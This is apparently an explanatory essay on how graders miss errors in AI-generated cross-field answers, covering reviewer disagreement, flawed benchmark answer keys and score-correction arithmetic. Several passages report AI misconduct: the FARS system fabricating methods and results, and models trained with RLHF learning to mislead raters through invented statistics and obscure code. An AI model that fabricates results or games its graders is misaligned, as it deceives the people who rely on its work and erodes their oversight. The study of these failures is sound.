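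Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper, which is a reason to use several graders and take each objection seriously. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as pairs of human reviewers, so adding AI reviewers would bring fewer new objections than adding human ones.

### Papers graded with the code at hand

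Some faults don't show in a paper's text. FARS, a system built by the company Analemma, chooses research questions about AI, runs the experiments and writes the papers without human help. It produced 166 papers in its first public run. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, collected 282 reviews of 140 of them. The reviewers were volunteers, mostly doctoral students, who chose papers that matched their research areas. They had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results.

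The average review score was 3.17 out of 10, where 6 means acceptable, and no score was above 6. One in six reviews formally recorded an integrity violation, affecting 39 papers in total. In 22 reviews, the reviewer described a method or baseline that the system appeared to have made up, and in 21, the reviewer described experimental results that it had fabricated or that nobody could verify. Even an expert in every relevant field could miss such faults when reading only the paper.

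Even with access to the code, reviewers didn't always report the same problems. They recorded 47 violations across 39 papers, so at most eight of these papers had violations recorded by two or more people. If the 39 papers had as many reviewers as the rest, about 26 of them had at least two reviewers. For most of those 26, then, one reviewer recorded a violation and another did not. The reviewers who didn't record one may have missed the problem or may not have considered it a violation.

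Reviewers hardly agreed about which papers were acceptable either. Of the 45 papers with a single reviewer, 14 received a 6, but only 2 of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers received a 6 from everyone. Those 95 papers had 237 reviews, 36 of which gave a 6. If reviewers had given those 6s independently of one another, we would expect about the same result, with one or two papers getting a 6 from everyone. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to rely on one person's approval.

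The reviewers seemed surer about faults than merits, which fits the earlier point that an answer is easier to reject than to accept. Those who gave a 0 rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.46 for those who gave a 6.

An AI reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, compared with a human average of 3.23 per paper. But the AI reviewer rated only 1.8% of the papers as acceptable, while human reviewers rated 11.4% as acceptable.

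Two of the human reviewers co-wrote the FARS paper, which could have made their reviews more lenient. Reviewers also used language models to help prepare about three quarters of the reviews, mainly for polishing and summarising.

### Graders who had answered the question themselves

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found graders who knew both the field and the exact question. They chose two AI papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

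One agent's paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other's scored 1, and the graders were confident in these scores. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, but they had tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and had presented weak negative results as real findings. The graders could judge these choices well because they had spent months on the same questions. For a cross-field answer, the equivalent grader would be someone who had already tried to combine the same two fields.

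Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The study also included only two papers, and the authors rejected both, so it can't show whether they would have approved a good one.

AI reviewers were just as strict here, which shows that AI graders aren't always too lenient. The agents asked for AI reviews of their drafts over dozens of rounds, and their own reviewing step never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews also raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but they did little good because the agents mostly added caveats when they needed to change the research.

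Ordinary peer reviewers have accepted a few papers written largely by AI, including one at a leading language-technology conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of quality, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. Peer review also depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

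### Agreeing that an answer is wrong, but not why

A grader can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured agreement on both the verdict and the reason. Twelve models solved school-level mathematics problems in eleven languages. An AI judge and native speakers of each language then checked 179 of the solutions. When a solution was wrong, they also decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

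The native speakers and the AI judge agreed almost perfectly about which answers were right (kappa = 0.932), but their agreement on the reasons for mistakes was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.093).

But people can agree about reasons. A second native speaker of each language judged the wrong solutions, and the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.659, excluding cases the second speaker found unclear. When Beesetty then gave the AI judge the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so most of the gap came from the original wording of the judge's task.

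A short definition and one example were enough for people to agree fairly well, which is encouraging for anyone who wants graders to explain their verdicts. However, the mistakes were visible in the solutions. A missing transfer condition isn't in the answer, so graders have to think of it before they can agree about it.

The AI judge also attributed translation errors to the models. In two related problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations didn't mention that some puppies had spots, which changed the right answer from 89% to 11%. Across 32 solutions to these problems, the AI judge marked the model 27 times as having noticed a detail and dropped it. The two groups of native speakers did so 4 and 8 times.

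Counts of each kind of mistake can also depend on the counting method. In Beesetty's study, half of the wrong solutions showed signs of more than one kind, so dropped details accounted for 26% to 76% of mistakes, depending on which kind the classifier checked for first. Bouras's two faults could also overlap, because a model that makes an idea more generic will often change the idea's mechanism too. Mechanism substitution is a real risk, but nobody knows how common it is.

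### The missing comparison

| Study | Who graded | Knowledge of both fields | Independent record of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Experts in the same field and in others | Not needed | Yes |
| Bouras | The author and three specialists | The author, and perhaps one specialist | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Students, and authors of related papers | Not a requirement | No |
| Kargupta and colleagues | Researchers in the target field | Not a requirement | No |
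| Kim and colleagues | Specialists in the paper's subfield | Not tested | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Volunteers who work on AI | Not tested | Partly, in code and logs |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors who had studied the same question | Not tested | No |
| Beesetty | Native speakers and AI judges | Not tested | For answers, not reasons |

None of these studies compared how well single-field experts, pairs of experts, and people who know both fields grade the same cross-field outputs, with errors identified beforehand. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much knowing a second field lowers the false approval rate, or whether two experts who talk to each other do as well as one person who knows both fields.

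Researchers could test graders with cross-field arguments that are known to work and faulty versions of each. One version would misstate the borrowed formula, another would get a fact about the target field wrong, and a third would state both correctly but apply the formula where a condition for transferring it doesn't hold. Graders would see a mix of sound and faulty versions, judge whether each one is sound, and name any flaw they found.

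If the demanding view is right, people who know both fields should clearly beat everyone else on the third version, but if panels are enough, pairs of experts should match them. Researchers could add non-experts assisted by AI critics to the same test. They would also need to report how many sound arguments each group approved.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose single-field experts approve 60% of the answers with a failed transfer condition, and people who know both fields approve 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

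7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.3² ≈ 39

verdicts on such answers from each group. If the rates were 60% and 50%, they would need about 384. Both figures assume that the verdicts are independent, so the real numbers would be higher if each person graded several answers. Even so, at an hour per verdict, 40 verdicts each from source experts, target experts, pairs and people who know both fields would take 200 hours of experts' time. Adding as many sound answers would double that to 400 hours, still less than the 469 hours that Kim and colleagues' scientists spent.

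## What mistaken grading does to scores, answer keys and trained models

Nobody will know how often graders approve wrong cross-field answers until someone runs that study, but developers still publish scores for cross-field answers. A score depends both on how often the model is right and on how often graders accept its mistakes, and a reader who sees only the score can't separate the two.

### How false approvals can reverse a ranking

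If c is the share of a model's answers that are right, then

approval rate = c × true approval rate + (1 − c) × false approval rate.

Solving for c gives the share of answers that are really correct:

true share correct = (approval rate − false approval rate) / (true approval rate − false approval rate).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that graders approve 90% of the right answers from each of two models. One model is right 50% of the time, but it writes so fluently that graders also approve 60% of its wrong answers. The other is right 60% of the time, writes more plainly and states its assumptions, so graders approve only 30% of its wrong answers.

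| Out of 100 answers | Polished model | Plainer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Right and approved | 45 | 54 |
| Wrong and approved | 30 | 12 |
| Approved in total | 75 | 66 |

The polished model scores nine points higher than the plainer model, although it is right less often. Two in five of its approved answers are wrong, compared with fewer than one in five for the plainer model. The formula recovers the true accuracy of each model, which is (0.75 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 50% for the polished model and (0.66 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 60% for the plainer one.

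But the formula only helps if the developer knows how often graders accept each model's mistakes. Suppose the developer has only an average false approval rate, 45%, and uses it for both models. The corrected scores are 67% for the polished model and 47% for the plainer one, which widens the polished model's false lead from 9 points to 20. Using the same two rates for both models cannot change their order, because the formula then subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both results by another fixed number.

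### How precise the correction has to be

Even when the developer estimates a separate false approval rate for each model, the estimates have to be quite accurate. The table shows the effect of a small error.

| Assumed false approval rate | Polished model, corrected | Plainer model, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points too low | 63% | 66% |
| 5 points too low | 57% | 63% |
| Exactly right | 50% | 60% |
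| 5 points too high | 40% | 56% |
| 10 points too high | 25% | 52% |

The polished model's corrected figure moves much more than the plainer model's, because graders hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For small errors, each point of error in the false approval rate shifts the corrected figure by about (1 − c) / (true approval rate − false approval rate) points, where c is the corrected figure as a fraction. The shift is 1.7 points for the polished model and 0.7 for the plainer one. If graders approved right and wrong answers equally often, the formula would divide by zero and the score could not be corrected.

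About 40 verdicts per group might be enough to show that knowing both fields helps a grader, but would be far too few to correct a score. A false approval rate of 60% estimated from 40 wrong answers has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the polished model's corrected score could be anything from about 0% to 67%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 wrong answers, and the corrected score would still range from 40% to 57%.

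The developer also needs answers known to be wrong, and the easiest way to get them is to plant flaws in correct ones. If the planted flaws are easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, the measured false approval rate will be too low and the corrected score too high.

### Why high agreement can hide the problem

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, so the agreement rates that many evaluations report as a sign of reliability can mislead. Suppose two banking experts grade 100 answers from the polished model. Each approves 45 of the 50 right answers and 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so each grades only 65 answers correctly. Yet they give the same verdict on 96 of the 100, with a kappa of 0.89, which most researchers would call excellent.

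Suppose two other graders each approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and make their errors independently. Each is right 90% of the time, but they agree only 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. A developer who picked the pair with the higher agreement would pick the less accurate graders.

The banking experts agree because they share blind spots. Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because when two graders give opposite verdicts on the same answer, at least one of them is wrong.

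### An answer key that reviewers did not have to check

Mistaken approvals also damage answer keys. If experts approve a wrong answer for a benchmark's key, every model that later gives the right answer loses a point.

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed it. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions, each with an answer and an explanation. The developers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

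Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

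The developers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each rationale. Reviewers mainly checked whether a question met the guidelines and spent only a few minutes on each, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Their approval therefore meant that a question suited the exam, but anyone who uses the answer key has to assume that the answers are correct.

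Testing questions on models first increased the share with wrong answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 questions that models solve and keeps 190. But it also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong answers, because a model that answers one correctly won't match the key. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees a question. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also traces the exam's high error rate to how its developers selected questions.

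Scoring can't reveal the mistakes either, because an AI judge compares each model's answer with the key and is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

### The FutureHouse audit and the reply

In 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how someone interpreted the question. The Decoder puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%.

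Volunteers had already had a chance to find these mistakes. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion*, the developers paid people to report significant errors, especially ones hard to notice, in a programme that ended on 21 March 2025. FutureHouse published its audit four months later.

The developers replied with lower figures. They had recruited students from leading American universities to audit the exam by solving 200 questions in full, used the results to clean it up, and then repeated the audit with 200 more questions. When an auditor flagged an error, the auditors, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. In the developers' final estimate, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers. A separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found a rate of about 18%.

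The rate in that separate review rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues think this rule explains most of the difference from FutureHouse's figure, and they argue that one dissenter isn't enough. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, and the others didn't. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm the answers. In some multiple-choice questions, the right answer is only the most plausible option, and a reviewer who looks for a published answer may wrongly reject it.

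These objections are reasonable, but if some answers are confirmed by a fact that only one reviewer knows, others will be refuted by such a fact. The discussions also included the question's author, who had an interest in defending it. So the true share of wrong answers in these subjects could be above 18%, and it could also be below FutureHouse's 29%.

Even at the lower figure, with 18% of a subject's answer key wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%. A model that makes the same mistake as the question's author, such as overlooking the same transfer condition, will get credit for it. None of these audits counted how many of the wrong answers came from combining two fields.

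### What happened when others corrected the exam

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the whole exam. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, while models made eight attempts at the question. When an entry had a fixable fault, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions.

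Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the rationale, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. They then tested models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections. In the table, "revised questions" are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original → corrected | Revised questions, original → corrected |
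|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had faulty wording or a wrong answer. The original exam made every model look worse than it was, some more than others. DeepSeek gained 11.5 points and Gemini gained 7.8. The overall order of these six models didn't change, although GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the revised questions.

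The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. Many of the answers it had seemed too sure of may have been right.

Some of the gain in accuracy may not be real. The experts saw the models' answers and, in some cases, the models' proposed corrections, so they may have moved a few answers towards what models tend to say. Zhai and colleagues treated this material as supporting evidence and left the decisions to people, but didn't measure how much it influenced those decisions.

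One correction shows how an answer can depend on which field the reader has in mind. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next piece of text and a larger model decides whether to accept it. A question asked how often a model would accept its own proposals if it did both jobs. The original answer was below 100%, because graphics chips give slightly different results when they do the same calculation in different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics. An engineer who had measured the rate on real chips could defend the original answer, so the correction is right only if the question is about theory.

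Zhai and colleagues list 19 kinds of fault, two of which matter a great deal for cross-field answers. "Domain misapplication" means using a rule outside the area where it is valid, and "missing prerequisite" means leaving out an essential assumption. Both apply to the answer about banks, but Zhai and colleagues don't say how common either one is. They are also inconsistent about the most common fault in the mathematics and biology rationales, calling it a conflict with established facts in one place and missing information in another.

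Rationales were often wrong even when answers were right. Among chemistry questions that failed the first check, experts judged 67% of the answers valid but 70% of the rationales invalid. Standard scoring ignores rationales, so a model can reason just as badly on such a question and still get full marks.

In September 2026, the exam's developers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 80% on it. Errors in an answer key matter more when scores are this high. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, those errors could account for up to a quarter of the points a model scoring 80% loses, compared with about 6% for a model scoring 20%.

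### Training a model on mistaken approvals

A wrong answer key misleads people about a model, but mistaken grades can also change the model itself if a developer trains on them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, tested whether this happens.

In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2, to make arguments that scored well with a reward model, which imitates human ratings. They tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

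In the programming task, another small model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

People then graded the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each task had 250 questions. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated false approval rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

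| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved | All verdicts that were mistaken | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

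The raters weren't trying less hard after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on reading answers, and they spent slightly longer than before on programs. But the trained models' mistakes were harder to see. In the reading task, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, the model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote, but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The program from before training had passed 58% of them.

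Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their output was correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggested that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not training in general.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the program cut each story off after about 480 tokens, the units in which a model reads text, although the average story had about 5,000. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question.

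The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could assess whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was true. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and giving it earned little extra reward. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

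Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design, because real raters also have too little time to check a long text. They pointed out that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment hadn't read the stories either. Fluri and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper didn't mention the missing stories. They argued that a developer who found such a problem in a real training run would treat it as a bug.

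They then repeated the experiment with three changes. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read the whole story, and gave the full story to both the model in training and the general reward model. They also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

A further experiment removed the full stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, to find out which change mattered. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so the model needed the full stories to learn the task. But unlike in the original experiment, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original fall must have depended partly on the older model or on how it was prompted.

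The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code that would be hard for raters to follow. Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment with the limits removed.

### What remains of the finding

The critique also has gaps. Fluri and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward, so they didn't test the setting that produced the 24.1-point rise. The retrained model was right more often, but they didn't ask people to grade its answers, so we don't know how convincing its remaining mistakes were.

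Even so, the higher accuracy would probably matter more. Suppose training made wrong answers as convincing as Wen and colleagues found with the general reward. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong and raters approve 46.7% of those, so about 24% of all answers are wrong and approved. After training, 28% are wrong and raters approve 70.2% of those, or about 20% of all answers. Raters would accept fewer wrong answers in total, although each wrong answer would be harder to catch.

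Wen and colleagues' measurements of their own models are still valid. Those models became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and real people approved more of their mistakes. But the results no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and we can infer little about commercial models from the size of the effect. The programming result holds up better than the reading results, but nobody has repeated it under more realistic conditions.

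Fluri and colleagues accept that, in theory, training on human approval clearly gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems whose developers trained them on user feedback.

The flaw in the experiment also resembles the problem with cross-field grading. A reward model without access to the story, much like an epidemiologist who doesn't know how banks fail, can't distinguish a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, so a model trained on either one's grades gets the same reward for both. Fluri and colleagues could fix this by supplying the story, but with a cross-field answer, the developer first has to find out what information the grader lacks.

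### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can't correct a score if the developer publishes only the score and how often the graders agreed. For cross-field answers, a report should also state which fields the graders knew, who checked the transfer conditions, how often graders approved planted flaws, and which answers no grader could judge. The table gives an invented example for a test with 400 questions.

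| What the developer reports | Example |
|---|---|
| Graders' fields | A source expert and a target expert for each answer |
| Who checked the transfer conditions | The two experts together for 310 answers, nobody for 50 |
| Answers no grader could judge | 40, each with the expertise it requires |
| Approval rate | 252 of the other 360 (70%) |
| Sound test answers approved | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Planted errors within one field approved | 20 of 200 (10%) |
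| Planted failures of a transfer condition approved | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The two kinds of planted flaw need separate rates rather than an average, because the correction depends on which kind of mistake the model makes. If all its mistakes lie within one field, the share of correct answers is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%. If they are all failed transfer conditions, it is (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 60%.

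The 40 answers that nobody could judge widen the range to between 54% of all 400 answers, if they are all wrong, and 78%, if they are all right. A developer who left them out would report a narrower range than the evidence supports, and would probably exclude the most unusual combinations of fields.

Zhai and colleagues already follow part of this practice by publishing the 689 uncertain questions with the reason for each doubt and the kind of expert who could settle it. Many of these questions are in fields where answers are hard to check. Among the physics, engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers remained uncertain.

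Planted flaws should be written in the tested model's style, since graders may forgive more in a fluent answer. Graders also shouldn't know which answers contain them. Only someone who knows both fields can write a convincing failure of a transfer condition, but that person could write a few hundred test answers and leave the grading to others.

### Release decisions

Developers use scores like these to decide whether to release a model and what restrictions to put on it. Suppose a developer will let a model advise bank regulators if it is right at least 70% of the time. The polished model from the earlier example is right only half of the time, but false approvals raise its score to 75%, so it would pass and regulators would act on its mistakes.

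In tests of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model's ability is the greater risk. Suppose a developer adds safeguards if a model can solve at least 40% of a set of harmful tasks that combine two sciences. The model can solve 50% of them, but graders reject 40% of its right answers because the combinations are unfamiliar, and they approve 10% of its wrong ones. Its measured score is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. Wrong answer keys have the same effect, because they also cause right answers to be marked wrong.

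Graders can also overstate a dangerous ability by approving plans that sound workable but would fail. The developer might then restrict a harmless model, which hurts its users but usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model without protection.

A developer with a range instead of a single score can allow for both risks by using the low end to judge whether a model is reliable enough and the high end to judge whether it is dangerous. The range in the example report is 54% to 78%, so the model would fail a requirement to be right 70% of the time, because the low end is below 70%. If the test had measured a dangerous ability with a limit of 70%, the developer would have to add the safeguards, because the high end is above the limit.
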